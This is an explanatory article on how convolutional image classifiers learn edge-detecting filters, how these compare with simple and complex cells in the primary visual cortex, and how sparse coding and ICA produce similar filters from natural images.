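# Edge-detecting circuits in image classifiers and their parallels with early visual processing

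## How filters and visual neurons detect edges

An image classifier is a program that names what a picture shows. Through most of the 2010s, the leading classifiers were convolutional neural networks, which pass the picture through a series of small pattern detectors. Programmers choose how many detectors to use and how they connect, but training on labelled photographs sets the numbers inside each detector. Lindsay (2020), in *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System*, dates the rise of these networks to 2012, when an eight-layer network called AlexNet far outperformed earlier programs on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in a thousand categories.

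An edge is a place in an image where brightness changes abruptly, such as the outline of a dark chair against a pale wall. Training produces edge detectors in a classifier's first layers even though nobody programs them in. It also produces detectors for lines, curves and changes of texture. Many of these detectors resemble nerve cells in the primary visual cortex (V1), the first area of the cortex to receive signals from the eyes. Physiologists described those cells in 1959, thirty years before the first convincing demonstration of a trained convolutional network, which read handwritten digits.

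The resemblance interests neuroscientists, who use trained networks as models of the visual system. It also interests researchers who want to know how a network produces its outputs, because an edge detector is small enough for a person to check every number in it.

### Filters, units and layers

A greyscale image is a grid of numbers, one for each pixel, with 0 for black and 1 for white. A colour image has three such grids, for red, green and blue. A filter, or kernel, is a much smaller grid of numbers called weights. To apply it, the program lays the filter over a patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel value beneath it and adds up the products. The sum is the filter's response at that position. Convolution repeats the operation at every position in the image. For a filter w and an image I, the response at position (x, y) is

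R(x, y) = Σᵢ Σⱼ w(i, j) · I(x + i, y + j) + b

where i and j run over the rows and columns of the filter and b, the bias, is a constant that raises or lowers every response equally. (Textbook convolution flips the filter before sliding it. Network software skips the flip, which makes no difference when training sets the weights anyway.) The sum is large when bright pixels lie under positive weights and dark pixels under negative ones, so a filter works as a template for one small pattern.

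Most convolutional networks then apply a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which turns negative values into zero and leaves positive values alone. Without a step like this between them, a stack of convolutions would amount to a single convolution with a larger filter, so a deep network could compute only what one layer can. With a negative bias, ReLU also acts as a threshold, so a weak match produces no output.

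The rectified responses of one filter form a grid called a feature map. A unit, or channel, is a single set of weights applied at every position in the image. A layer is a set of units that take the same input. Units in the second layer take weighted sums over all the feature maps of the first, so their weights specify how much of each earlier pattern should appear at each nearby position. Many networks also pool, keeping only the largest value in each small neighbourhood of a feature map. Pooling shrinks the map and makes the output less sensitive to the exact position of the pattern.

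*Convolutional neural networks for vision neuroscience* (Celeghin, Borriero and colleagues, 2023) identifies local connections and shared weights as the features that distinguish convolutional networks from older designs, in which every unit received input from the whole previous layer. A 3-by-3 filter has nine weights for a greyscale image, while a unit connected to every pixel of a 224-by-224 image would need 50,176. However, a first-layer unit in a convolutional network receives input from only a tiny part of the image. A unit's receptive field, a term network researchers borrowed from physiology, is the region that can affect the unit, together with the pattern it prefers there. Receptive fields grow with depth, so a 3-by-3 filter applied to the output of another 3-by-3 filter draws on a 5-by-5 patch of the original image.

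### An edge filter worked by hand

Engineers designed edge filters long before networks learned them. One of the best known, the Sobel filter, has these weights:

```
-1   0   1
-2   0   2
-1   0   1
```

Suppose the filter lies over a vertical boundary with black (0) on the left and white (1) on the right, so that each row of the patch is 0, 0, 1. The left and middle columns contribute nothing, and the right column contributes 1 + 2 + 1, so the response is 4. On a uniform patch, whether black, white or grey, the negative weights cancel the positive ones and the response is 0. If white is on the left and black on the right, each row is 1, 0, 0 and the response is −4, which ReLU turns into 0. Detecting both kinds of vertical edge therefore requires a second unit with all the signs reversed.

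The Sobel filter's response depends on the edge's orientation. A horizontal boundary, black above white, has pixel values of 0, 0, 0 in the top two rows and 1, 1, 1 in the bottom row. The filter's weights of −1 and 1 in the bottom row cancel, so the response is 0. A diagonal boundary, with rows 0, 0, 1 and 0, 1, 1 and 1, 1, 1, gives 1 + 2 + 0 = 3. The filter therefore separates vertical from horizontal edges completely but hardly distinguishes a vertical edge from one at 45 degrees.

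Its output is also ambiguous because the response to a vertical step depends on the difference between the two sides. A step from 0.2 to 0.7 gives 2, as does a step from 0 to 0.5. A faint vertical edge can therefore produce a smaller response than a strong diagonal one. A single edge filter's output is not enough to determine orientation, so any later stage that uses orientation has to compare several filters.

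### From the retina to the cortex

In mammals, the signal passes through two stages of filtering before it reaches an orientation detector. Light-sensitive cells in the retina drive the retinal ganglion cells through intermediate cells. The ganglion cells' fibres form the optic nerve, and many of them end in the lateral geniculate nucleus, a relay in the thalamus. Cells there send fibres on to V1. Celeghin and colleagues add that this is the best-studied of several routes. Others bypass V1 through the thalamus and the midbrain, and visual areas beyond V1 keep between 20% and 80% of their activity after damage to V1, depending on the study.

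In 1953 Stephen Kuffler found two types of ganglion cell in the cat's retina. An on-centre cell fires more when light falls on a small round region of the retina and less when light falls on the ring around it. An off-centre cell does the reverse. Physiologists call this arrangement centre-surround. The usual mathematical model is a "difference of Gaussians", a narrow bell-shaped curve minus a broad one. A crude digital version is a 3-by-3 filter with 8 in the middle and −1 in the other eight places. It gives 0 on a uniform patch. If bright pixels have value 1 and dark pixels 0, it gives 8 − 5 = 3 when centred just inside the bright side of an edge, whether the edge is vertical, horizontal or diagonal. A centre-surround cell therefore marks where brightness changes but not which way the edge runs.

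The two regions nearly cancel under even illumination, which explains why such cells respond weakly to diffuse light. In his Nobel lecture, *Evolution of Ideas on the Primary Visual Cortex, 1955-1978*, Hubel (1981) linked this to the way a white object still looks white when the sun goes behind a cloud, though it reflects far less light. Cancellation only partly explains this, because dimmer sunlight reduces every brightness, and therefore a fixed filter's output, by the same factor. Real cells also adjust their sensitivity to the prevailing light. The surround opposes the centre more strongly in the thalamus than in the retina, and Hubel remarked that strengthening this opposition was for many years the only known function of the thalamic stage.

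A trained network may help explain why the visual system has a centre-surround stage. Celeghin and colleagues describe a network whose designers restricted the number of units at its simulated retinal output to imitate the limited number of fibres in the optic nerve. Centre-surround units then formed in the early layers, and orientation-selective units formed in the layers after them. Ordinary classifiers have no such bottleneck and develop oriented filters in their first layer.

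### Recordings from cats and monkeys

David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel began recording from the cat's visual cortex at Johns Hopkins University in 1958, intending to extend Kuffler's method. They placed a fine tungsten electrode next to a single cell in an anaesthetised animal, shone small spots of light on the retina and listened for the cell's electrical impulses over a loudspeaker. For about a month the cells barely responded. Then, as Hubel recalled, one cell began to fire rapidly while he and Wiesel were sliding a glass plate with a black dot on it into the projector. The cell was responding to the faint straight shadow that the edge of the glass cast on the retina, not to the dot, and it fired only when the shadow lay within a narrow range of orientations.

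Hubel and Wiesel (1959) gave the first full account in *Receptive Fields of Single Neurones in the Cat's Striate Cortex*, a study of 45 cells in the striate cortex (V1) of 24 cats. They mapped each receptive field by moving a spot of light about one degree across and marking where it raised or lowered the firing rate. The maps had excitatory and inhibitory regions, like those of retinal cells, but the boundaries between the regions were straight. One typical cell had a tall, narrow excitatory strip between two inhibitory flanks. A one-degree spot in the middle produced weak firing, and an eight-degree spot covering the whole field produced none. A vertical slit of light, one degree wide and eight degrees long, produced strong firing. The same slit turned horizontally had no effect, even though it still covered the central area where the small spot alone had made the cell fire.

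A cell with a vertical excitatory strip between inhibitory flanks does the same arithmetic as a Sobel filter. A vertical slit of light falls entirely on the strip, where the weights are positive, while a horizontal slit crosses a little of the strip and more of the flanks, so the contributions cancel. Another cell had just two regions, side by side, and responded best to a boundary between light and dark. Moving the boundary slightly, so that light spilled into the inhibitory region, eliminated the response.

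Three years later, Hubel and Wiesel (1962) reported on a larger sample of 303 cells from 40 cats in *Receptive Fields, Binocular Interaction and Functional Architecture in the Cat's Visual Cortex*. They classified 233 cells as simple and 70 as complex. A simple cell had to have separate excitatory and inhibitory regions. The effects of light had to add up within each region and cancel between opposing regions, and the map made with spots had to predict the cell's response to other shapes. A simple cell therefore behaves approximately like a linear filter followed by a threshold. It responds to an edge or bar with a particular orientation, position and polarity (which side is dark). Turning the bar by more than 5 to 10 degrees usually reduced the response greatly, a much sharper orientation preference than the Sobel filter has.

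Hubel and Wiesel fully mapped only 116 of the 233 simple cells. They studied the other 117 mainly with moving stimuli and acknowledged that some of those might have turned out to be complex. Of the 116 mapped cells, only 17 had the two-sided layout of an edge detector. The other 99 had a central strip with flanks on both sides, which suits a bar or line better than an edge, so "edge detector" is only a loose name for most of the mapped cells.

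Complex cells also had a preferred orientation, but researchers could not predict their responses from maps made with small spots of light, and often could not make a map at all because the spots had little effect. One cell with a receptive field 16 degrees long responded to a vertical edge anywhere in the field, but did not respond when light covered the whole field. Other complex cells responded best to a thin slit anywhere in a much wider region. Widening the slit sharply reduced the response, whereas it should have increased the response if the region were uniformly excitatory.

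Complex cells were defined from the start by their tolerance of position, but they vary in how well they tolerate a change of polarity. The 1962 evidence for polarity tolerance is more mixed than common descriptions suggest. The cell with the 16-degree field fired when an edge with light on the left came on, but when the light was on the right, it fired only when the stimulus went off. Many other complex cells fired both at the start and at the end of a stimulus. In *Receptive Fields and Functional Architecture of Monkey Striate Cortex*, Hubel and Wiesel (1968) found that some edge-preferring complex cells responded to an edge and to its mirror image, while others responded to only one.

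The monkey study used 6 spider monkeys and 16 macaques. Hubel and Wiesel found the same types of cell as in cats, but with smaller receptive fields and greater sensitivity to orientation. They could fix the preferred angle of most cells to within 5 to 10 degrees, compared with 10 to 15 degrees in cats. Of 272 macaque cells, they classed 25 as simple, 177 as complex and 53 as "hypercomplex", their name for cells whose response falls when a line extends past a certain length. Simple cells made up 9% of the macaque sample, compared with 77% of the cat sample. Hubel and Wiesel doubted the low figure because simple cells in the monkey seemed to be small and hard to isolate, and some electrode tracks stopped before reaching the layers where they are most common. The cell types have held up better than the counts, though later work revised the hypercomplex class because some otherwise simple cells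 had the same sensitivity to length. By 1981 Hubel preferred to call this property "end-stopping" and to apply the term to both simple and complex cells.

### The Gabor function

Spot maps give the rough layout of a simple cell's field. Later physiologists measured the fields more finely by presenting rapid sequences of random noise and working out which pixels tended to influence firing, a method that assumes the cell is approximately linear, as *Orientation selectivity properties for the affine Gaussian derivative* (2025) explains in its account of the field. The standard formula for the resulting shapes is the Gabor function, a striped wave under a bell-shaped envelope:

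g(x, y) = exp( −(x′² + γ²y′²) / 2σ² ) · cos( 2πx′/λ + φ )

x′ = x cos θ + y sin θ,  y′ = −x sin θ + y cos θ

The second line rotates the coordinates so that x′ measures distance across the stripes and y′ distance along them. The angle θ sets the orientation, and at θ = 0 the stripes are vertical. The wavelength λ is the width of one full cycle, a light stripe plus a dark one, so it determines how thick a bar the filter matches. The envelope's width is σ. A larger σ includes more stripes, which makes the filter more selective for width and orientation but less precise about position. The ratio γ sets the envelope's shape, with values below 1 stretching it along the stripes. Subtracting the coordinates of a new centre from x and y moves the filter there.

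The phase φ shifts the stripes under the envelope, which determines what the filter detects. At φ = 0, a positive stripe lies in the middle with negative stripes on either side, and the filter detects light bars. At 180 degrees, the signs reverse and it detects dark bars. At 90 and 270 degrees, a positive and a negative region meet at the centre, and the filter detects edges, with light on the left at 90 degrees and on the right at 270. The Sobel filter is a rough, pixelated version of the 270-degree case. Most of Hubel and Wiesel's types of simple cell correspond loosely to different phases, and those with asymmetrical fields fall somewhere between a pure bar detector and a pure edge detector.

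Quaia and Krauzlis (2024), in *Object recognition in primates*, built a model of V1 from Gabor filters at four wavelengths, four orientations and four phases. They set σ to 40% of the wavelength, which is typical of orientation-selective cells in macaques and cats. An envelope this narrow has room for little more than a central stripe and its two neighbours. It also means that the positive and negative parts of a bar detector (φ = 0) fail to cancel by about 4% of the envelope's total, so diffuse light would produce a small response. In an edge detector, the two parts cancel exactly by symmetry.

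Quaia and Krauzlis set the negative outputs of their filters to zero and passed the rest to a simple classifier that had to tell faces from other objects. Accuracy exceeded 80% on realistic images that varied in size, angle and background. A model with centre-surround filters instead of Gabor filters did considerably worse, but it also gave the classifier only 886 numbers, compared with 7,088 from the Gabor model. The experiment suggests that orientation filters make differences in shape available to a classifier that can only add up weighted inputs.

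Gabor filters leave out some well-known behaviour of simple cells, and *Brain-inspired algorithms for processing of visual data* (Strisciuglio, 2021) describes two such omissions. A V1 cell responds to about the same range of orientations at high and low contrast, but a filter with a fixed threshold responds to a wider range as contrast rises. A pattern at right angles to the preferred one also suppresses a real cell's response, which a linear filter cannot reproduce because that pattern adds zero to its output. The Gabor function is best treated as a description of a simple cell's receptive field, since modelling the cell's full behaviour requires further terms. Some V1 neurons have receptive fields that do not fit the function well.

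### How the brain might build simple and complex cells

In 1962 Hubel and Wiesel proposed a two-step scheme for how a cell's inputs produce its response. In the first step, they suggested, a simple cell receives excitatory connections from a group of on-centre cells in the thalamus whose receptive fields lie along a straight line. None of those cells has a preferred orientation, but a bar of light along the line excites all of them, while a bar across it excites only one or two. The surrounds of the same cells form the inhibitory flanks, perhaps reinforced by off-centre cells on either side. Placing on-centre cells along one side of a boundary and off-centre cells along the other would produce an edge detector.

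On the same proposal, a complex cell receives input from many simple cells that share an orientation but differ slightly in position. Any one of them can excite it, so it responds to an edge of that orientation anywhere in the larger region. A simple cell is more selective than its inputs because it needs them to occur together. The complex cell then loses some of that selectivity for position. Hubel and Wiesel found this change especially interesting, and speculated that repeating the step from simple to complex cells could let an animal recognise a shape wherever it appears.

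The support for this was indirect. The central strips of simple fields were about as wide as the centres of thalamic fields, as the scheme requires. Hubel and Wiesel found no cells with properties intermediate between the thalamic and simple types. Cells with the same preferred orientation also lay together in columns running through the depth of the cortex, where they could easily connect. But nobody had traced the connections. Hubel and Wiesel wrote that one ought to examine a cortical cell's inputs one by one, but that the techniques of the day seemed hopelessly inadequate. They called their diagrams "obviously tentative", and in 1968 described the whole hierarchy as "possibly over-simplified". In his 1981 Nobel lecture, Hubel still listed the exact wiring behind orientation selectivity as unknown. He also noted that the scheme doesn't explain why about half of complex cells fire much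 more for movement in one direction than in the other. Adding up simple cells probably cannot produce that without inhibitory connections that act after a delay.

Some later models keep the first step but drop the Gabor function. Strisciuglio describes one, called CORF, that nonlinearly combines the outputs of aligned difference-of-Gaussians filters. It reproduces both effects that Gabor filters miss and finds contours in images more accurately. This makes the 1962 idea about thalamic inputs more plausible, although a model can match a cell's behaviour without matching its connections.

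Kunihiko Fukushima also based the Neocognitron, a network he built in 1980, on this scheme. Its "S-cells" apply one grid of weights across the image, its "C-cells" combine S-cells of the same kind at neighbouring positions, and the two steps then repeat. Lindsay traces modern convolution and pooling to this design. This history limits what a resemblance between networks and brains can prove, because people designed the networks to have local filters, position-tolerant pooling and receptive fields that grow with depth. For Lindsay, a network supports a theory of vision only where it matches biology in ways its designers did not build in. The weights inside the filters could be such a match, because training sets them.

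### The energy model of complex cells

Adding up simple cells at staggered positions gives tolerance of position. Combining cells of different phase achieves something similar at a single position, and deals with polarity as well. This is the idea of the energy model, which became the standard mathematical account of complex cells. It takes two Gabor filters that are identical except that their phases differ by a quarter of a cycle (90 degrees), squares both responses and adds the squares:

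E = (response at phase φ)² + (response at phase φ + 90°)²

When the stimulus is a striped pattern with the filters' own orientation and wavelength, the first filter's response is proportional to A cos ψ and the second's to A sin ψ, where A is the pattern's strength and the angle ψ is the position of its stripes. These expressions omit signs, which squaring removes. The sum of the squared responses is proportional to A² and doesn't depend on ψ. Sliding the stripes changes only each filter's share of the sum. The first filter contributes all of it at ψ = 0 and 0.75 of it at 30 degrees, where the second contributes the other 0.25. Exchanging light and dark reverses the sign of both responses, so it doesn't change the sum either. Turning the stripes to another orientation still reduces both responses together, so E depends on orientation but not on phase. For a single edge, E does fall as the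 edge moves out from under the envelope, but it falls smoothly, whereas either filter's response alone would swing between positive and negative.

Neurons cannot fire at a negative rate, so a biological version needs at least four simple cells, two per filter, one for the positive part of the filter's response and one for the negative part. Quaia and Krauzlis add the rectified outputs of four Gabor filters with phases of 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, without squaring them, and regard this as more realistic. As the striped pattern moves, the sum varies between A and about 1.41 A. This is slightly less steady than with squaring, but still far steadier than the output of one simple cell, which falls to zero.

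Max pooling takes the largest response of one filter over neighbouring positions. This gives tolerance of position but not of polarity, because all the responses come from a filter with a single polarity. Tolerance of polarity requires a later unit with positive weights to at least two filters of different polarity, and the network has to learn those weights during training.

### Features, circuits and the tools for studying them

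A feature is a property of the image that a unit, or a combination of units, represents. Examples are "a vertical edge, dark on the left" and "a vertical edge of either polarity". A circuit is a set of units and the weights between them that together compute a feature. The 1962 diagrams of simple and complex cells are hypotheses about circuits in this sense. In an artificial network, researchers can read the weights directly instead of guessing at the connections. If they think a unit detects edges of both polarities, they can look up which earlier units feed it and whether each connection is positive or negative.

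Reading the weights works best in the first layer, where each weight applies directly to a pixel. Deeper units need other methods, such as feature visualisation. This method starts from an image of random noise, calculates how a small change to each pixel would alter the chosen unit's response, changes all the pixels slightly in the direction that raises the response, and repeats these steps hundreds or thousands of times. The result is predictable for a single linear filter, because a copy of the filter's own pattern produces the largest response among images of equal contrast. Results for deeper units can be surprising. The method produces one image that drives the unit strongly, which may look unlike any photograph.

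Researchers can also run many photographs through the network and collect dataset examples, the patches that produce a unit's strongest responses. If nearly all of them contain a curve that opens to the left, it is reasonable to hypothesize that the unit detects such curves. But these examples can be ambiguous, since a unit that responds to fur and one that responds to dogs may respond most strongly to many of the same pictures. The strongest responses are also a small and unusual sample of a unit's behavior. Hubel and Wiesel faced a similar difficulty with complex cells. They could not usefully map these cells with spots of light, so they had to try one shape after another, and they warned that such a search can make a cell's preferred stimulus look simpler or more complicated than it is.

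A tuning curve is more systematic. The experimenter varies one property of a stimulus, such as its orientation, holds the rest constant and plots the response. The Sobel filter's responses of 4, 3 and 0 to edges at 0, 45 and 90 degrees from the vertical are three points on a very broad tuning curve. Researchers can show the same stimuli to a network and an animal and compare the curves directly. Lindsay cites work that found similar tuning to size in units and neurons, but different tuning to orientation.

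Comparing a whole network with recorded neurons requires a statistical measure. Researchers show the same images to both, then use some of the images to fit a weighted sum of the network's unit responses to each neuron's firing. They test the fit on the remaining images, usually by correlating the predicted responses with the measured ones. A fit can score well by combining hundreds of units, even if none of them individually resembles the neuron.

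Even a perfect model would fall short of a correlation of 1, because a neuron's response to the same image varies from one presentation to the next. Noise-normalised correlation corrects for this. The experimenter repeats the images, uses the agreement between repeats to estimate the highest correlation any model could reach, and divides the model's correlation by that ceiling. A model that reaches 0.6 where the ceiling is 0.8 has a noise-normalised correlation of 0.75. When a neuron has few repeats or responds erratically, the ceiling is low and uncertain, and dividing by it magnifies any error in the estimate. Some papers square the correlation and report the share of explainable variance, which turns 0.75 into 0.56, so published scores are comparable only if they use the same measure.

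## Sparse coding: edge filters learned from natural images without labels

Hubel and Wiesel's recordings showed that many V1 neurons respond to edges and bars, but not why a visual system would have them. One possible reason is that edge filters give an economical description of natural scenes. If so, a program that searches for economical descriptions of photographs should arrive at edge filters without labels or instructions to look for edges. Several groups had tried this by the mid-1990s, but none had obtained a complete set of filters with the three main properties of simple cells, which respond to a small region, to one orientation and to a limited range of widths. Olshausen and Field reported the first such set in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996).

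### The objective

Olshausen and Field's model treats a small image patch as a weighted sum of patterns called basis functions:

I(x, y) ≈ Σᵢ aᵢ φᵢ(x, y)

Each basis function φᵢ is a grid of numbers the same size as the image patch. Every patch uses the same basis functions but has its own coefficients aᵢ, which specify how much of each basis function to add. A code is sparse if only a few coefficients are far from zero for each patch.

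In a companion paper, Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Natural image statistics and efficient coding*, wrote the quantity to minimise as

E = Σₓ,ᵧ [ I(x, y) − Σᵢ aᵢ φᵢ(x, y) ]² + λ Σᵢ S(aᵢ/σᵢ)

The squared term is the reconstruction error, the difference between the patch and the weighted sum. The other term penalizes active coefficients, and the constant λ sets how strongly. Dividing each coefficient by σᵢ, its typical size, puts them all on the same scale. Olshausen and Field tried three penalty functions, |x|, log(1 + x²) and −exp(−x²), and got similar results with each.

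All three penalties favour a few large coefficients over many small ones. Suppose one description of a patch uses a single coefficient of 1 and another uses two coefficients of 0.71, so that the squares add up to about 1 in both. With σ = 1, the |x| penalty rises from 1 for the single coefficient to 1.42 for the pair, and the log(1 + x²) penalty rises from 0.69 to 0.82. If both descriptions reconstruct the patch equally well, the program uses the single coefficient.

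### Inferring coefficients and updating filters

Neither the coefficients nor the basis functions are known at the start, so the program alternates between them. Given a patch, it holds the basis functions fixed and adjusts the coefficients until E stops falling. Apart from constant factors, each coefficient changes at the rate

bᵢ − Σⱼ Cᵢⱼ aⱼ − (λ/σᵢ) S′(aᵢ/σᵢ)

Here bᵢ is the ordinary filter response of φᵢ to the patch, and Cᵢⱼ is the overlap between φᵢ and φⱼ, which is the response of one to the other. S′ is the slope of the penalty, which pulls the coefficient towards zero.

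The overlap term makes the coefficients compete. Suppose two basis functions of length 1 have an overlap of 0.8, and the patch is an exact copy of the first. As ordinary filters, they would respond with 1 and 0.8. In sparse coding, once the first coefficient reaches 1, it subtracts 0.8 × 1 from the input to the second, leaving 0. The penalty makes the real values slightly different. Each coefficient therefore depends on the other basis functions as well as on the patch.

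After computing the coefficients for a batch of patches, the program changes each basis function in proportion to the average of aᵢ(I − Î), where Î is the reconstruction. If the reconstruction is too dark at some pixel whenever aᵢ is positive, φᵢ becomes brighter at that pixel. The program also rescales the basis functions to keep all coefficients at equal variance. Otherwise it could reduce the penalty by enlarging the basis functions and shrinking the coefficients, without making the code sparser.

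### The filters that result

Olshausen and Field took 16-by-16-pixel patches from ten photographs of natural surroundings in the American northwest. They first amplified the fine detail, because broad variations in brightness account for most of the variance in natural images and would otherwise dominate the squared error. They also removed the finest detail, which contains artefacts of the square pixel grid. The 192 basis functions started as random numbers and stabilised after about 4,000 updates, or 400,000 patches.

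Almost all the basis functions became small, oriented patterns of light and dark stripes, with different positions, orientations and widths. A few were broad patterns that extended across the image patch. The learned patterns allowed a much sparser code, with a reconstruction error of 10% of the image variance. The kurtosis of the coefficients rose from 7 before training to 20 after it. Kurtosis measures how far a distribution combines a sharp peak with long tails, and it is 0 for a bell curve.

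Basis functions are patterns for building an image, whereas physiologists measure the patterns that make a cell respond. To compare like with like, Olshausen and Field mapped each unit with single bright spots, much as Hubel and Wiesel had mapped neurons. The maps closely resembled the basis functions. On average the basis functions were 1.3 times as long as they were wide, compared with about 2 for simple cells. Their bandwidth, the range of stripe frequencies they respond to, was 1.1 octaves, compared with about 1.5 for simple cells. (An octave is a doubling of frequency.)

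A control experiment suggests that the algorithm learned localised edge filters because of structure in the photographs, and would not learn them from every kind of image. Olshausen and Field generated artificial images by adding together a few isolated pixels, a few full-width gratings or a few Gabor patterns. In each case the algorithm recovered the patterns they had used.

### Why edges make a sparse code

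An edge that crosses an image patch determines the brightness of dozens of pixels. Describing the edge takes dozens of numbers in a code with one coefficient per pixel, but roughly one in a code that includes a matching edge pattern. Most small regions of a photograph contain few edges, so most coefficients in an edge code can stay near zero.

The same regularity can be described in terms of waves, since any image is a sum of striped waves of different widths. A sharp step from dark to light contains waves proportional to sin x, (sin 3x)/3, (sin 5x)/5 and so on, all of which rise through zero at the same point. Shifting each wave by a random amount leaves the amount of each wave unchanged but destroys the edge. An edge therefore depends on waves of different widths lining up at one place, which is called phase alignment.

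Olshausen and Field point out that natural contours are curved and irregular, so their position and orientation change with scale. The waves therefore line up only over a limited range of widths, and filters with bandwidths of about 1 to 2 octaves capture this alignment best. Alignment across all widths would instead favour very thin edge detectors.

Principal component analysis (PCA), a standard method of compressing data, cannot detect phase alignment. It finds orthogonal patterns that account for as much variance as possible and whose coefficients are uncorrelated. To find them, it uses only the correlations between pairs of pixels, which depend on how strong each wave is in the images but not on where the waves line up.

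In natural images, the correlation between two pixels depends mainly on their separation, not on where they lie in the picture. Multiplying a matrix of such correlations by a wave gives back the same wave at a different strength. PCA finds the patterns that this matrix only rescales, so its components are waves that extend across the whole patch. Olshausen and Field found such waves when they applied PCA to patches of 8 by 8 pixels. Images with randomised phases, which contain no edges, gave components that looked identical.

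They also showed the limits of pairwise statistics with a picture of squiggly lines. They measured how often each combination of black and white occurred in pairs of pixels up to 8 pixels apart, then generated a new image with similar pair statistics. The new image had no lines. When they used the frequencies of 3-by-3 blocks instead, short oriented segments appeared. Recognising a line requires comparing at least three points, because any two points lie on some line.

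### Independent component analysis

Bell and Sejnowski (1997), in *The "Independent Components" of Natural Scenes are Edge Filters*, arrived at similar filters from a different starting point. They followed the neuroscientist Horace Barlow, who regarded edges as "suspicious coincidences" among pixels and proposed that visual neurons remove redundancy by responding as independently of one another as possible. Independence is a stronger condition than zero correlation because it requires that one filter's output give no information about another's.

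Many different sets of filters have uncorrelated outputs, including the extended waves of PCA and tiny centre-surround filters, which roughly resemble cells in the retina and thalamus. Independent component analysis (ICA) chooses among such sets by making the outputs as independent as it can. Bell and Sejnowski's version passes each output uᵢ through an S-shaped function, yᵢ = 1/(1 + exp(−uᵢ)), and changes the filters so that the y values carry as much information as possible. The filters settle only when the average of (2yᵢ − 1)uⱼ is zero for every pair of different filters. Because y is a curved function of u, this average includes terms such as uᵢ³uⱼ, which depend on more than the pairwise correlations that PCA uses.

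Bell and Sejnowski trained 144 ICA filters on 17,595 patches of 12 by 12 pixels, taken from four scenes of trees and leaves. Most became localised and oriented. The ICA outputs had an average kurtosis of 10.04, compared with 3.74 for PCA and 4.5 for the centre-surround filters. ICA therefore produced a sparse code without an explicit penalty on active units. However, its S-shaped function works best when the underlying components have sharply peaked, long-tailed distributions, so the method itself assumes sparseness. This makes its agreement with sparse coding weaker evidence than agreement between two unrelated principles would be.

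The learned filters also depended on how the experimenters preprocessed the photographs. Most of Bell and Sejnowski's filters were very fine, whereas those in the cortex span a wide range of scales. When they ran ICA on Olshausen's preprocessed images instead, the resulting basis functions covered several scales and resembled his. The ICA learning rule is also hard to reconcile with biology, because each weight change requires information about the other units' outputs, and Bell and Sejnowski could not identify a specific mechanism that would supply it.

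### How the learned filters differ from V1

Comparing averages, such as 1.1 and 1.5 octaves, is a weak test because two populations can have similar averages but very different members. Ringach (2002), in *Spatial Structure and Symmetry of Simple-Cell Receptive Fields*, compared the full range of shapes. He showed anaesthetised macaques rapid sequences of gratings, reconstructed each simple cell's receptive field from its responses and fitted a Gabor function to it. He discarded 37 of 107 measurements because the eyes might have moved, which left 70 cells. He then fitted the same function to published ICA filters and to receptive fields from a later version of Olshausen's sparse coding network.

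For each field, Ringach calculated the width and length of the bell-shaped envelope as multiples of the stripe wavelength. A field with small values on both measures is a round blob, and larger values mean more stripes and greater elongation. Almost all the learned filters had more stripes than the macaque cells. Apart from differences in position, orientation and size, the ICA filters were nearly identical in shape, while those from sparse coding varied more. Neither method produced many round fields with weak orientation preferences, which are common in macaque V1. The excess of stripes fits the 1996 figures, since a filter with more stripes responds to a narrower band of frequencies.

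Sparse coding did better on symmetry, as its filters tended to have the layout of an edge detector, and so did the most sharply tuned macaque cells. The macaque cells as a whole fell into two clusters, one bar-like and one edge-like, although earlier studies of cats had found all the intermediate phases equally often.

Ringach thought it premature to reject either theory. The predicted shapes depend on the training images, their preprocessing and the algorithm, and nobody had explored those choices thoroughly. Squared error may also be the wrong measure of a good reconstruction, or the function of simple cells may not be to reconstruct the image at all. But his results rule out the claim that the existing versions of ICA and sparse coding had reproduced the population of simple cells. Olshausen and Field had acknowledged that their algorithm did not yet account for direction selectivity in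 simple cells or for the highly nonlinear responses of neurons at later stages of the visual pathway.

### Similar filters, different selectivity

Even filters that match closely in shape could behave differently. In *Selectivity and robustness of sparse coding networks* (2020), Paiton, Frye and colleagues trained three models on a million patches of natural images. Each model had 256 input pixels and 768 units, so its code was overcomplete, meaning that it had more elements than the input has effective dimensions. Olshausen and Field had examined such codes in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997).

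Two of the models were autoencoders, networks that learn to reproduce their input from the activity of an internal layer. One was linear and based on ICA, and the other was a sparse autoencoder that passed each weighted sum through an S-shaped function. (Researchers have since used sparse autoencoders to analyse activity in InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google published in 2014.) The third model used sparse coding, in which units inhibit one another in proportion to how much their filters overlap.

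Sparse coding and both autoencoders learned oriented, Gabor-like filters, but the sparse coding units responded to a narrower range of grating orientations. In these autoencoders, a unit's response depends only on how well the image matches its own filter. In sparse coding, a grating tilted slightly away from a unit's preferred angle also excites units that match the grating better, and these inhibit the first unit.

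The three models had different weights, which could have accounted for some of the difference. Paiton and colleagues therefore also compared sparse coding units with linear units that had identical filters. For each unit, they counted how many of 100,000 natural patches produced at least half its maximum response. The sparse coding units responded this strongly to fewer patches, and those patches matched their filters more closely. The competition between units must have caused this difference, because the filters were the same.

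Recordings from macaques include both sharply and broadly tuned simple cells. Paiton and colleagues suggest that at least some of these cells are more selective than a single layer of filters could be without competition. Responses to gratings alone are not enough to confirm this, because a sufficiently elongated Gabor filter can also have narrow orientation tuning. A picture of a unit's weights therefore does not fully show what the unit detects when other units in the same layer can inhibit it.

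### Random receptive fields

Sparse coding and ICA both assume that the exact shapes of the filters matter. Pandey, Pachitariu and colleagues (2022), in *Structured random receptive fields enable informative sensory encodings*, proposed a looser account, in which receptive fields are random patterns with a suitable size and smoothness. Their model draws each filter from a Gaussian distribution in which the covariance between the weights at positions t and t′ is

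C(t, t′) = exp( −|t − t′|² / 2f² ) · exp( −(|t − c|² + |t′ − c|²) / 2s² )

An equivalent method is to blur random noise so that weights within a distance f of each other are similar, then multiply it by a bell-shaped window of width s centred at c. The resulting filters have irregular positive and negative regions and need not be edge filters.

Pandey and colleagues fitted this formula to the receptive fields of 8,358 neurons in mouse V1, adjusting only f and s. The mismatch between the model's covariance and the measured one was 0.30, compared with 0.98 for independent random weights and 0.97 for smooth random weights without the window. The fit therefore depends on localisation as well as smoothness.

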